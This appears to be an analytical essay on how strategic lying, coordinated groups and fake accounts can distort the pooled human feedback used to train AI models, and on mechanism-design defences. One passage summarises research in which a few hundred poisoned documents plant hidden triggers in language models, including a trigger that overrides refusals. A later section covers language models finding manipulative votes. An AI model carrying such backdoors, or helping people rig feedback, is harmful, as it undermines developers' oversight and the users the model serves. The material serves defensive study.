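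Dilution also fails when people act together, because their reports are no longer independent. Suppose a million people vote at random, with even odds, while another 1,000 agree to vote the same way. The million votes typically leave one side ahead by about 1,000, so the group decides the result about 68 percent of the time. If the million lean 51 to 49, the lead is about 20,000, and a group of 2 percent could overturn it. One actor with enough false accounts could do the same. Averages are harder for a small group to move. The same 1,000 people could shift the bluntness dial by only about 0.01 points.

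A third problem is that training may respond to the number of false examples rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents that each contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training data.

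Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These attacks differ from ordinary misreporting because the clean data contained no examples of how to respond to the trigger, so nothing competed with the poisoned examples. When people disagree about how an assistant should handle a question, honest feedback on that question competes with the false feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for RLHF on pooled comparisons, if the questions in training match those in use, only the proportion of labelers who choose each answer to each question affects how well the model serves people. A thousand false choices therefore have little effect among a million honest ones on the same question,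 but they could determine how the model handles a product or a local politician that no one else has rated.

The poisoning experiments leave other gaps. Souly and colleagues poisoned documents and model answers, while a labeler only chooses between answers someone else supplies. They mention earlier attacks on the comparisons used in RLHF, but those studies didn't test how success changes with the amount of clean data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger). Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

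### Limiting influence with differential privacy

A developer can limit each person's influence directly rather than rely on the size of the crowd. One method, from privacy research, is differential privacy. A randomized rule is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than e^ε. When ε is small, the result reveals little about any one person. McSherry and Talwar pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that such a rule also gives people little reason to lie.

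The proof takes three steps. Suppose a person assigns every outcome a value between 0 and U. Let P(s) be the probability of outcome s if they report honestly, and Q(s) the probability if they lie.

1. Differential privacy guarantees that Q(s) ≤ e^ε P(s) for every outcome.
2. Multiplying both sides by the value of each outcome and adding up shows that the expected value of lying is at most e^ε times the expected value of honesty.
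3. The gain from lying is therefore at most (e^ε − 1) times the expected value of honesty, which can't exceed U. So the gain is at most (e^ε − 1)U.

With ε = 0.01, no one can gain more than about 1 percent of U by misreporting, whatever people's preferences are and whatever the others report. This guarantee requires no payments. The impossibility theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite don't rule it out, because honesty is only approximately the best strategy.

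The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. Changing the reports of k people can multiply a probability by up to e^(kε), which is why Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, say the protection against collusion is useful only when k is much smaller than 1/ε. For 10 people and ε = 0.01, each member's gain is at most about 11 percent of U. For 100 people, the formula gives 172 percent, which sets no limit. Privacy also limits how far probabilities can fall, and a tighter calculation that includes this lowers the bound to 46 percent, still far too high to discourage a campaign.

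McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism is a general way to build such rules. It gives each option a score, such as its number of votes, and picks the winner at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to win. If one person can change a score by at most 1, an option with score q wins with probability proportional to e^(εq/2).

The risk of choosing the less popular option depends on the size of the group. With two options and ε = 0.01, the leading option has a 62 percent chance of winning if it is ahead by 100 votes, and more than 99 percent if it is ahead by 1,000. If 1,000 people split 55 to 45 percent, the minority's choice would therefore win 38 percent of the time. Among a million voters, a lead of a tenth of a percentage point is 1,000 votes, so the leading option would be nearly certain to win.

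### When honesty matters as little as lying

The cap limits what people can lose by lying as much as what they can gain. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that under McSherry and Talwar's rules every report is about as good as any other, so honesty has no special advantage. They also use a pricing example to show that lying can be a person's best strategy whatever the others do, and can worsen the outcome.

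The same thing can happen with a shared AI. Suppose 10,000 people score two models, X and Y, from 0 to 1, and the exponential mechanism chooses between them with ε = 0.01.

| | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 6,000 people, honestly | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Each of 4,000 people, honestly | 0 | 1 |
| Honest total | 3,600 | 7,000 |
| Total if the 6,000 report 1 and 0 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

If everyone reports honestly, Y is almost certain to win. Any of the 6,000 can raise X's chances by exaggerating, and with only two options this can never backfire. Each person gains very little by doing so, far less than the guaranteed limit. But they all have the same small incentive, so they don't need to coordinate. If all of them exaggerate, X is almost certain to win and the group loses nearly half the welfare it could have had.

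Nissim and colleagues respond to their own objection by adding a small chance that a lie will hurt the person who told it. Their example is about job-training programmes, but it also applies to an assistant. Suppose a developer can maintain only two of three styles, plain, chatty and formal, and each user can then choose between those two. A user who likes plain best and formal least might report chatty as the worst, to improve plain's chance of being kept. The developer usually picks the pair with the exponential mechanism, but with a small probability q picks a pair at random and locks each user into whichever of the two they claimed to prefer. If that random pair is chatty and formal, the user who lied is stuck with formal.

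Honesty is then strictly the best strategy if

q × p × γ ≥ 2ε,

where p is the chance that a random draw exposes the lie and γ is what the liar then loses. If users value their first, second and third choices at 1, 2/3 and 1/3, both p and γ are 1/3 for the least costly lies. With ε = 0.001, a q of 1.8 percent is enough. The developer can lower ε and q as the number of users grows, and the expected loss compared with the best outcome shrinks at the rate of √(ln n / n).

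This works only if people make some choice of their own after the shared decision. If everyone gets the same policy on refusals, there is no individual choice for the developer to lock. Nissim and colleagues mention that a small chance of a random dictatorship could also reward honesty. But with n people, the dictatorship would follow any one person's report only one time in n, so in a large group the penalty for lying would be very small.

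Other researchers have tried to keep both honesty and privacy. According to *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011), Nissim and colleagues give up differential privacy to make honesty exactly optimal, but later work by Xiao achieves both. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) also achieves both, but it uses payments, which few people who give feedback would accept.

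### Medians that limit each person's pull

Medians also cap each person's influence, as on the bluntness dial, and they do it without randomness. When people report settings on several scales at once, a developer can use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. Each report pulls the result toward itself with the same force, however far away it is.

In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2023), El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, Sadegh Farhadkhani, Rachid Guerraoui and Lê-Nguyên Hoang found that a person can still gain by misreporting when preferences are combined using the geometric median, which caps each person's influence. In a large group, however, misreporting can improve that person's result by at most a certain factor, which depends on how the others' preferences are spread.

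Suppose 400 people set an assistant's bluntness and length from 0 to 10. A hundred each want (4, 5), (6, 5), (5, 1) and (5, 9), so the geometric median is (5, 5). A newcomer whose ideal is (9, 9) then joins. An honest report moves the result about 0.0125 points closer to that ideal. But the others' reports make bluntness easier to shift than length, so the newcomer does better to put more of their fixed pull on bluntness. Reporting (9, 6) moves the result about 0.0146 points closer, which is 17 percent more than honesty achieves but a gain of only about 0.002 points.

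With few raters, even a median gives each person a lot of influence, and a single rater decides the result alone. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2024), by Youssef Allouah, Guerraoui, Hoang and Oscar Villemaud, deals with this by pulling results toward a default. On the bluntness dial, with a default of 5, the developer would choose the setting z that minimises

sum of |z − each report| + (z − 5)² / (2L).

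Each additional person can then move the result by at most L. If L is 0.5, a lone rater who reports 10 moves the dial only from 5 to 5.5. On a single scale, this formula is equivalent to adding fixed ballots at regular intervals around the default, as in Moulin's rules, so honesty remains the best strategy for people with single-peaked preferences. But small groups of honest people get less than they want. Three raters who all want 8 get only 6.5, and reaching 8 takes six.

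In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan (2024) propose giving more weight over time to labelers whose past feedback proved accurate, so a lie now can reduce a labeler's influence later. Suppose a labeler thinks there is a 70 percent chance that users will prefer an answer, and the developer measures accuracy by squared error. Reporting 70 percent gives an expected error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90 percent raises it to 0.25. Hao and Duan prove that their scheme makes labelers truthful, and they test it in simulations. But the developer must judge accuracy against some standard, and if that standard is what most users prefer, a labeler who honestly reports a minority's wishes will look inaccurate and lose influence.

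### What a cap costs a minority

A cap on influence also limits people who honestly care a great deal. Suppose 95 users of an assistant mildly like tables and emoji, and 5 users rely on screen readers that can't handle them. Switching to plain text would make each of the 95 worse off by 0.1 and each of the 5 better off by 10, for a total loss of 9.5 and a total gain of 50. If the developer counts no one's preference as more than 1, the total gain counts as only 5, and the developer keeps the tables and emoji.

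Raising the cap above 1.9 would let the five win. It would also let five people win if they only slightly preferred plain text but claimed to need it, leaving the other 95 worse off. No cap can separate these cases, because the reports are identical. The developer would have to learn about the need in some other way, such as by testing the assistant with a screen reader.

Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in their four datasets, but they caution that people's preferences may depend on things their lists of features leave out.

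### How much is at stake

Differential privacy limits what a person can gain by lying to a share of the most they could get from the outcome, so the incentive to lie grows with the stakes. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about one cent when the most they could get is a dollar, and about $100 when it is $10,000. A large crowd also discourages lying less as the stakes rise. A 0.08 percent chance of deciding a vote is worth less than a tenth of a cent when a dollar is at stake, and about $8 when $10,000 is.

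This supports what Wojtowicz and colleagues expect, that misreporting is a minor issue for chatbots now but will grow with the stakes, although they do not measure how often people misreport today. Few users have much to gain by lying about an assistant's tone. But some organisations, such as a company whose product an assistant might recommend to millions of people, already have a lot at stake in what chatbots say.

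## Do people report honestly when honesty is their best strategy?

A strategyproof rule removes the gain from lying, but people who don't realise this may lie anyway. Most of the evidence comes from studies of auctions and of how school places and medical jobs are allocated. These studies count any untrue report as a misreport, whatever the reason.

### Matching students to places

Many school and job systems use a procedure called deferred acceptance:

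1. Each applicant applies to the first programme on their list.
2. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected applicants apply to the next programme on their lists. A programme that prefers a newcomer to someone it has kept drops that person.
4. When no rejected applicant has a programme left to try, the provisional places become final.

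Applicants' best strategy is to rank programmes in their true order of preference. Ranking an unlikely programme first doesn't hurt their chances at the next one, because it treats late applicants the same as early ones.

In a 2006 laboratory experiment on school choice, Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez found that about 30 percent of applicants misreported under this rule. More did so under top trading cycles, another strategyproof rule, in which people swap places. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer cite this result and several similar ones in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, but point out that laboratory participants have little at stake and little time to learn the rule. They therefore looked for misreports in a real system.

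Israel's graduate programmes in psychology adopted a version of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programmes offer places both with and without funding, and applicants rank the two separately. The funding is prestigious and comes with no conditions, so hardly anyone should prefer to go without it. Yet of the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in such a programme, 137 (19.5 percent) ranked it above the funded place or left the funded place out. The organisers had explained in several ways that honest ranking was the best strategy. The true share of misreports may be higher, because no one can tell from a list whether an applicant has hidden their favourite programme.

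American medical students also apply for their first jobs through deferred acceptance. In *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, Li (2024) cites an estimate that an applicant has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by lying. In a survey by Alex Rees-Jones, 17 percent of the 579 students who responded said their list didn't match their true preferences. Only 5 percent gave strategic reasons. Others mentioned family or location, which may be part of their true preferences. Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek avoided this ambiguity by giving recent applicants a paid task that used the same algorithm, and 23 percent submitted untrue rankings.

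### Sealed bids and rising prices

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This is the VCG payment for a single object, since the winner pays what the object would have been worth to the next bidder. Bidding honestly is the best strategy because a person's bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do.

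In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Choosing when to quit is equivalent to choosing a sealed bid, so the two auctions should produce the same price. In 1987, John Kagel and colleagues tested this by having people bid 30 times for a prize, each knowing its cash value to them. If everyone bids honestly, the final price should match the second-highest value. It did in 76 percent of ascending auctions but in at most 20 percent of sealed-bid auctions.

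Kagel's comparison involved only two groups of bidders for each format. Li (2017) repeated it in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* with 18 groups of four for each. In the first five rounds, the price differed from the price under honest bidding by an average of $8.04 in sealed-bid auctions and $3.19 in ascending ones. In the next five, the average differences fell to $4.99 and $1.77. For comparison, an honest winner could expect to make only about $4.

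Hassidim and colleagues note that experiments have also found misreporting under the pivot mechanism, which applies VCG payments to shared decisions. So a developer who charged groups for their influence over a shared AI couldn't assume that the groups would understand why honesty is their best strategy.

### What makes honesty obvious

To explain the difference between the two auctions, Li calls a rule obviously strategyproof if, at every point where a person could first depart from honesty, the worst possible result of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible result of departing.

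Suppose a prize is worth $10 to you and the price in an ascending auction has reached $8. If you quit now, you get nothing, which is also the worst that can happen if you stay and plan to quit at $10. Once the price passes $10, staying can only lose you money. You don't have to think about the other bidders.

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, an honest bid of $10 might lose and earn nothing, while a bid of $11 might win at a price of $5. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of honesty. Seeing that the lie is still pointless requires noticing that whenever $11 wins at $5, $10 would also have won at $5. Li proves that a strategy is obviously best exactly when a person can recognise it as best without this case-by-case reasoning.

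Few rules meet the standard. Among auctions that give the object to whoever values it most and charge only the winner, only the ascending auction does. No version of top trading cycles meets it when three or more people take part, and deferred acceptance doesn't meet it in general either.

Honesty is also not obviously best under the median rule for the bluntness dial if people submit their numbers all at once. Someone whose ideal is 8 could report it honestly and get 0, if the other four all report 0, or could report 10 and get exactly 8, if the others' reports put the median there. The developer could instead raise the dial from 0 and stop as soon as anyone objects. Honesty is then obviously best, because objecting too early stops the dial at its current setting, while waiting can only bring it closer to the person's ideal. But the dial would stop at 2, the lowest of the five ideals, and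 the total distance from people's ideals would be 15 instead of the median's 8.

The standard is a strict test of simplicity, since it excludes even a majority vote between two options, which few people would find confusing. Random dictatorship can meet it with no downside if the developer picks one person at random and then asks only that person what they want.

Li's experiment included a similar comparison. The same 144 participants, in groups of four, divided four cash prizes in order of priority. Some groups submitted ranked lists, while in others people took turns picking from the prizes that were left. With lists, 36 percent of games ended differently than they would have if everyone had played their best strategy, compared with 7 percent when people took turns. In a single-round version with 404 new participants and prizes twelve times as large, the rates were 40 percent with lists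 and 8 percent with turns.

Presenting a rule differently can help people understand it, even if the rule stays the same. Li's later review mentions an experiment in which people bid more honestly in sealed-bid auctions when the presentation made clear that the format was similar to an ascending auction.

### Explaining a rule as a menu

A developer can also make honesty look sensible by describing the rule as a menu of the results a person can get. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) notes that every strategyproof rule can be described this way. For the median rule, the developer could write, "Other people's answers fix a range of settings. You will get the setting in that range closest to the one you name."

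In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested menu descriptions on 542 people, some recruited online and some at Cornell University. Each person read one of five descriptions of the same rule, played ten rounds against three computerised players for cash prizes, and then answered 18 questions about whether lying could help.

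| Description | Average quiz score | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Steps of deferred acceptance | 56% | 56% |
| Steps, arranged as a menu | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategyproofness | 62% | 53% |
| Menu, without the steps | 71% | 59% |

Learning how the rule worked did little to help people see that honesty was their best strategy. About three-quarters of those taught the usual steps could work out a result correctly on their first try, but the group as a whole scored hardly better on the quiz than people who had been taught almost nothing. The short menu description raised quiz scores the most but changed behaviour only modestly.

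Honesty differed sharply between people with lower and higher quiz scores, which the averages don't show. Among people who scored below about 75 percent, roughly half of rankings were honest, and a better score made little difference. Most people who scored above about 80 percent ranked honestly in at least 80 percent of rounds. An explanation may therefore have little effect on honesty until people fully understand it.

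### Confusion, distrust, self-expression or fear of disappointment

These quiz results suggest that confusion is an important cause of misreporting, although people who understood the rule may also have been more careful in general. Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues (2017) reviewed evidence from several countries in *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* and found that misreporting was more common among people with lower cognitive ability and people who expected stronger competition.

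Some people may understand the explanation but not believe it. Li points out that the American medical match once wrongly claimed that its rule rewarded honesty, and that Google made the same mistake about its advertising auctions. Even if a rule is strategyproof, the operator may not follow it. A seller who sees sealed bids of $100 and $60 could invent a rival bid of $99. In an ascending auction, a seller who invents a rival risks driving away the only real bidder. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) proves that, in its setting, the ascending auction is the only strategyproof auction in which the seller has no reason to cheat. The ascending auction requires both less reasoning and less trust, so its success in experiments can't show which matters more.

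People's wish to express their views can't explain much of this evidence. Participants who ranked cash prizes had no view to express, and the Israeli organisers had assured applicants that their lists would never become public. People may care more about expressing themselves when they rate a chatbot's political answers, but these studies can't show how much more.

Fear of disappointment is harder to rule out. Someone who ranks a long shot first may get their hopes up and feel rejection as a loss, so they may prefer not to rank it first. This would explain why people with poor prospects misreport more. In the Israeli match, applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely as others to rank an unfunded place above a funded one or leave the funded one out. Using Li's data on ranked prizes, Hassidim and colleagues estimate that the same person was about three times as likely to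 misreport when they had the lowest priority as when they had the highest.

But confusion would produce the same pattern if people wrongly thought that aiming high wasted a chance. Taking turns removes both problems, because everyone can see which prizes are left. The quiz results favour confusion, since understanding a rule shouldn't make a rejection hurt less, and Hassidim and colleagues also think confusion is the more likely cause. Still, 41 percent of rankings were untrue even with the best description, so none of these studies rules out a mixture of causes.

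### What carries over to rating AI answers

Labelers rarely know how a developer will combine their choices, so a strategyproof training method wouldn't by itself give them a reason to be honest. They may also have reasons to hide their preferences even if they don't want to change the model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose labelers in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Agreeing with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time counted against an applicant. A labeler hired this way has reason to guess what the researchers want.

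The harm from mistaken reports depends on the rule. On the bluntness dial, the median doesn't change when people above it exaggerate, but under random dictatorship a mistaken report can change the odds. Suppose the three people who want questions about household chemicals answered without a warning decide that their policy can't win and name the warning instead. The chance of getting their favourite policy then drops from one-third to zero. If people with unpopular views give up as readily as weak applicants do, a strategyproof consultation would still understate what minorities want.

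An explicit request for honesty may help. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, Brown, Park and Velez (2026) studied a setting where workers had two best strategies, one truthful and one better for the workers as a group. Workers chose the truthful one more often when the experiment presented a misreport as an explicit lie. A developer could try this by asking labelers to state which answer they personally prefer, but only if the task is to report their own taste.

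Labelers may not have a stable preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated on a 100-point scale. One labeler scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The median labeler's scores differed by at least 15 points in 56 percent of pairs. Across all labelers' pairs combined, the share was only 20 percent, so the median probably reflects many labelers with few pairs each.

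In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Leaving out the most inconsistent labelers changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The scale may explain part of that difference, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't show that the consistent labelers were right, or that removing the others would produce a better model.

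These inconsistencies aren't strategic, but they complicate any guarantee of strategyproofness, which compares a person's report with their true preference. They also make lies harder to detect, because a labeler who shifts a few scores by 15 points to help a cause looks much like one who has changed their mind.

### Will AI assistants find profitable lies?

People who lie when honesty is best because they are confused may also fail to find lies that work. An AI assistant could help them find such lies. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether language models can do this. It consists of 600 elections, each with five voters, three to five options and one of five voting rules. The model plays one voter, with a given ranking of the options, and sees the other four ballots. In half the elections, that voter can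 gain by misreporting the ranking. The test also varies the instructions, for example by reminding the model that honest voting is important.

The researchers haven't yet reported results for any language model, only baselines. In the elections where a lie could help, a random valid ballot produced a gain 22 percent of the time. They also describe an earlier study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate votes, often with limited information. The networks exploited the Borda count relatively easily, which matters for RLHF because reward models approximately follow it. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest options one by one, was harder to exploit.

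An assistant that can run code may not need to be good at strategy, because with so few options it could try every possible ballot, as the researchers' program does. The main obstacle would be finding out how other people will vote.

Under a strategyproof rule, the same assistant could tell a confused person that honesty is their best strategy. If people rely on such advice, misreporting should become rarer under strategyproof rules and more common under other rules. Many people might also get the same advice from one assistant, so supporters of one answer could all rank the same rival dishonestly low without having spoken to each other.

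## What happens when one actor can pose as many people?

Medians, caps and payments all limit what one participant can do, but a developer who collects feedback online usually cannot tell whether several accounts belong to the same person. Douceur named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a study of networks that keep copies of data on several machines to guard against faulty computers. This precaution fails if the machines all belong to one owner. Remedies that count or cap individuals likewise fail if one person controls many accounts.

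### Honest reports, counted many times

Someone with extra accounts can gain influence without lying about what they want, so removing the gain from lying doesn't stop them. On the bluntness dial, the person at 8 can't raise the median above 5 by exaggerating. But if that person opens four more accounts and truthfully enters 8 in each, the median of the nine numbers is 8.

A cap of one unit per account becomes a cap of m units for someone with m accounts. Under the rule that starts from a default of 5 and lets each rater move the dial by at most 0.5, one person with ten accounts can move it to 10. With differential privacy, the limit of e^ε on the effect of one report becomes e^(mε). If nine people draw lots for a random dictator, one of them who enters nine extra names holds 10 of the 18 tickets.

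VCG payments fail too. In the earlier example with three groups, one actor who registers as both group 2 and group 3 can get model Y for free.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, found a related weakness when a seller offers several items at once. Suppose a bidder values each of two items at 7, and a rival wants only the pair, which it values at 12. Bidding under one name, the bidder wins both items and pays 12, the value the rival would otherwise have received. If the bidder instead uses two names and bids 7 for one item under each, both names still win, but each pays only 5. This is because the rival would have won and received 12 if either name had been absent, while the other name now receives 7, and each name pays the difference. The bidder therefore pays 10 in total instead of 12.

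Yokoo and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if everyone's best strategy is to report honestly under a single name, whatever the others do. They prove that no false-name-proof auction of several items can always give the items to the bidders who value them most.

### Voting when accounts are free

The limits on voting are even tighter. Suppose a rule for choosing between A and B treats the two options alike and never makes anyone worse off for voting. If each option has one vote, the choice must be a fair coin toss. A second vote for A can't raise A's chances, because it might come from the person who cast the first. It can't lower them either, because a second supporter of A would then do better by not voting. The same applies to every further vote for A, so the votes can affect the outcome only if they all agree, and even 100 votes for A against one for B still lead to a coin toss.

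*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) describes which rules remain possible with more than two options. The most responsive one draws two options at random, picks one if every voter prefers it, and otherwise tosses a coin. The nine people who disagreed about household chemicals disagree about every pair of policies, so refusing, warning and answering would each have a one-third chance, the same as if nobody had voted. When the developer could count people, a majority vote on a random pair gave the warning a two-thirds chance.

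Removing chance from the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider people whose only extra ballots are copies of their own. If a copy must neither help nor hurt the person who submits it, it can't change the result. The result can then depend on which rankings people submit, but not on how many people submit each one. They prove that no rule without chance can meet this requirement and treat all options alike.

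A developer can still favour some options in advance. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a proof about separate yes-or-no behaviours, such as citing sources. It assumes that people judge each behaviour independently and that every combination can win. Under those assumptions, a strategyproof and false-name-proof rule must adopt each behaviour either when at least one person wants it or only when everyone does. A developer can also raise the bluntness dial from 0 until someone objects, because a second objection from the same person changes nothing. Under each of these rules, one person can overrule everyone else.

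### Cost against stake

Extra accounts are rarely free, and even a small cost changes the result. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let everyone vote once for free and charge c for each further vote, measured as a share of what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have at least one vote and A leads by d votes, their rule chooses A with probability

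min(1, 1/2 + c × d).

An extra vote raises the probability that the voter's preferred option wins by at most c, so a voter never gains more from the vote than it costs to cast. Among false-name-proof rules that treat both options alike and never make anyone worse off for voting, this rule gives the leading option the highest possible chance of winning at every score. The leading option is certain to win once its lead d reaches 1/(2c).

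According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), vendors openly sell the text-message verification that platforms require for new accounts. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 for an American number and $4.93 for a Japanese one.

| Value of winning to one voter | Lead needed at $0.26 per account | Lead needed at $4.93 per account |
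|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20 votes | 2 votes |
| $1,000 | 1,924 votes | 102 votes |
| $1 million | 1,923,077 votes | 101,420 votes |

Suppose a million people split 51 to 49, a lead of 20,000 votes, and extra accounts cost $0.26 each. If nobody has more than $1,000 at stake, the leading option is certain to win. If one voter has $1 million at stake, the rule has to cut that option's chance to 50.5 percent to remain false-name-proof. Wagman and Conitzer prove that for a fixed c, the cost of an extra account relative to what a voter has at stake, the rule almost always agrees with the majority once the group is large enough. But c has to be set for the person with the most at stake and the cheapest source of accounts, and a developer may know neither.

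A developer could keep the ordinary majority vote and accept the risk. Overturning the lead of 20,000 would then take 20,001 false accounts, costing about $5,200 with American phone numbers or $98,600 with Japanese ones, both well below $1 million. These figures are rough because vendors' numbers vary in reliability. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's over 90 percent.

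A's supporters can also split the cost of an extra vote for A, since they all benefit from it. If ten of them split it equally, each pays a tenth. Wagman and Conitzer designed a second rule to withstand such groups, but its outcome depends much less on the votes. When c is 0.1, a two-to-one majority in a large population wins only about 57 percent of the time.

### Logins, phone numbers and fees

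Most defences make each account harder to get. Requiring an email login adds very little difficulty. CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, hinder automatic registration, but someone can still open several accounts by hand, as Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*. A limit on accounts per internet address has to be loose because many people may share one address.

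Phone numbers cost more, though the price varies by country. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo identification rules. But many platforms let someone register an account in one country and use it to influence people in another. A worldwide consultation is therefore only as well protected as the cheapest country it accepts. During the study, that might have been Russia, at $0.08. (Vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, after Russia banned registration by third parties.) A phone requirement also shuts out people who share a phone and discourages those who don't want their number attached to a political opinion.

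The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how much each may do. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of an attack that takes N actions, when each account may perform m of them:

⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + any one-off cost.

The brackets mean rounding up. If an attack takes 20,000 ratings and each account may give 100, the attacker needs 200 accounts, which cost $52 at the American price. A limit of five ratings per account raises this to 4,000 accounts and $1,040, but it also stops honest enthusiasts from rating more. Making each action more expensive, for example by requiring a CAPTCHA every time, increases the second term instead. The same paper concludes that such measures can make an attack much more expensive but can't stop a well-funded attacker, who could hire people to vote.

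A developer could charge voters directly, but the fee would have to be about $50 per vote to make 20,001 false votes cost more than $1 million. Few honest people would pay that for a vote that almost certainly won't change the outcome, and many couldn't afford it. In paid comparisons and surveys, the developer pays each participant, so an actor earns more money with every extra identity.

A system can test newcomers by making them use up some resource, such as computing power. Douceur's analysis explains why no level of difficulty suits everyone. If the weakest honest participant can pass the test, an attacker with 100 times that participant's resources can pass it at least 100 times. A test hard enough to stop the attacker excludes the weakest participants first.

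### Waiting periods and networks of trust

Some systems count input only from accounts above a certain age. This excludes honest newcomers as well as attackers who first hear of a consultation when it opens. It does little against someone who creates accounts in advance. Douceur shows that a test of resources has to cover all identities at once, or an attacker can reuse the same resources for each identity in turn. Waiting doesn't use up anything, so an attacker can age a thousand accounts as easily as one. An attacker without time to wait can buy existing accounts, which the Cambridge researchers found smaller vendors reselling.

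Friendships are harder to fake than accounts. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a defence for platforms that know who is connected to whom, as Facebook did when it polled its users about new terms of use in 2009. An attacker can link false accounts to each other and to their own real account, but strangers should reject requests from people they don't know. The attacker's real account is then the only link between the false accounts and everyone else. The platform starts from some accounts it knows are genuine, and excludes any account that would be cut off from them if one other account were removed. If up to k people might conspire, it excludes any account that would be cut off if k others were removed. It repeats the check until no more accounts are excluded.

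The method excludes real people with few connections, who may be new to the platform or keep to themselves. It also depends on other users being careful about whose requests they accept. If the platform guards against only one conspirator and a single well-connected outsider accepts a request from one false account, the attacker's whole cluster gains a second link to the rest of the network and may pass. Douceur found a similar weakness in systems where existing members vouch for new ones. If q members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who gets q false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

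### Checking only the votes that matter

A developer who is willing to check identities may not need to check everyone's. Conitzer, in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposes collecting votes first and asking for proof afterwards. Suppose A beats B by 600 votes to 400. The developer asks 401 of A's voters to identify themselves. Someone who voted under several names can answer for only one of them, so if all 401 turn out to be different people, A has more genuine supporters than B could have. If some don't respond, the developer removes their votes and starts again with the rest.

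In general, the developer has to check at least two reports from every set that one person could have profited by submitting. The 400 people who voted for B and 199 of A's supporters never have to identify themselves. But an honest voter who refuses to give a name loses their vote. If the question is whether an assistant should discuss abortion or criticise a government, the side with more to fear from being identified may lose for that reason alone.

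### Personhood credentials

Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that he gave no method for ensuring each person gets only one identity. In practice this takes manual or in-person checks, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

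*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposes a way for websites to limit each person to one account without learning who anyone is. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it. The person's phone can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. The website receives a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit, so it can recognise someone who tries to open a second account. Each website receives a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records to track the person.

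If a developer accepts credentials from several issuers, one person may hold one from each. The cap of m units then applies again, but m is at most the number of issuers. Relying on a single issuer would prevent this, but it would also give that issuer the power to exclude people from every service that requires its credential.

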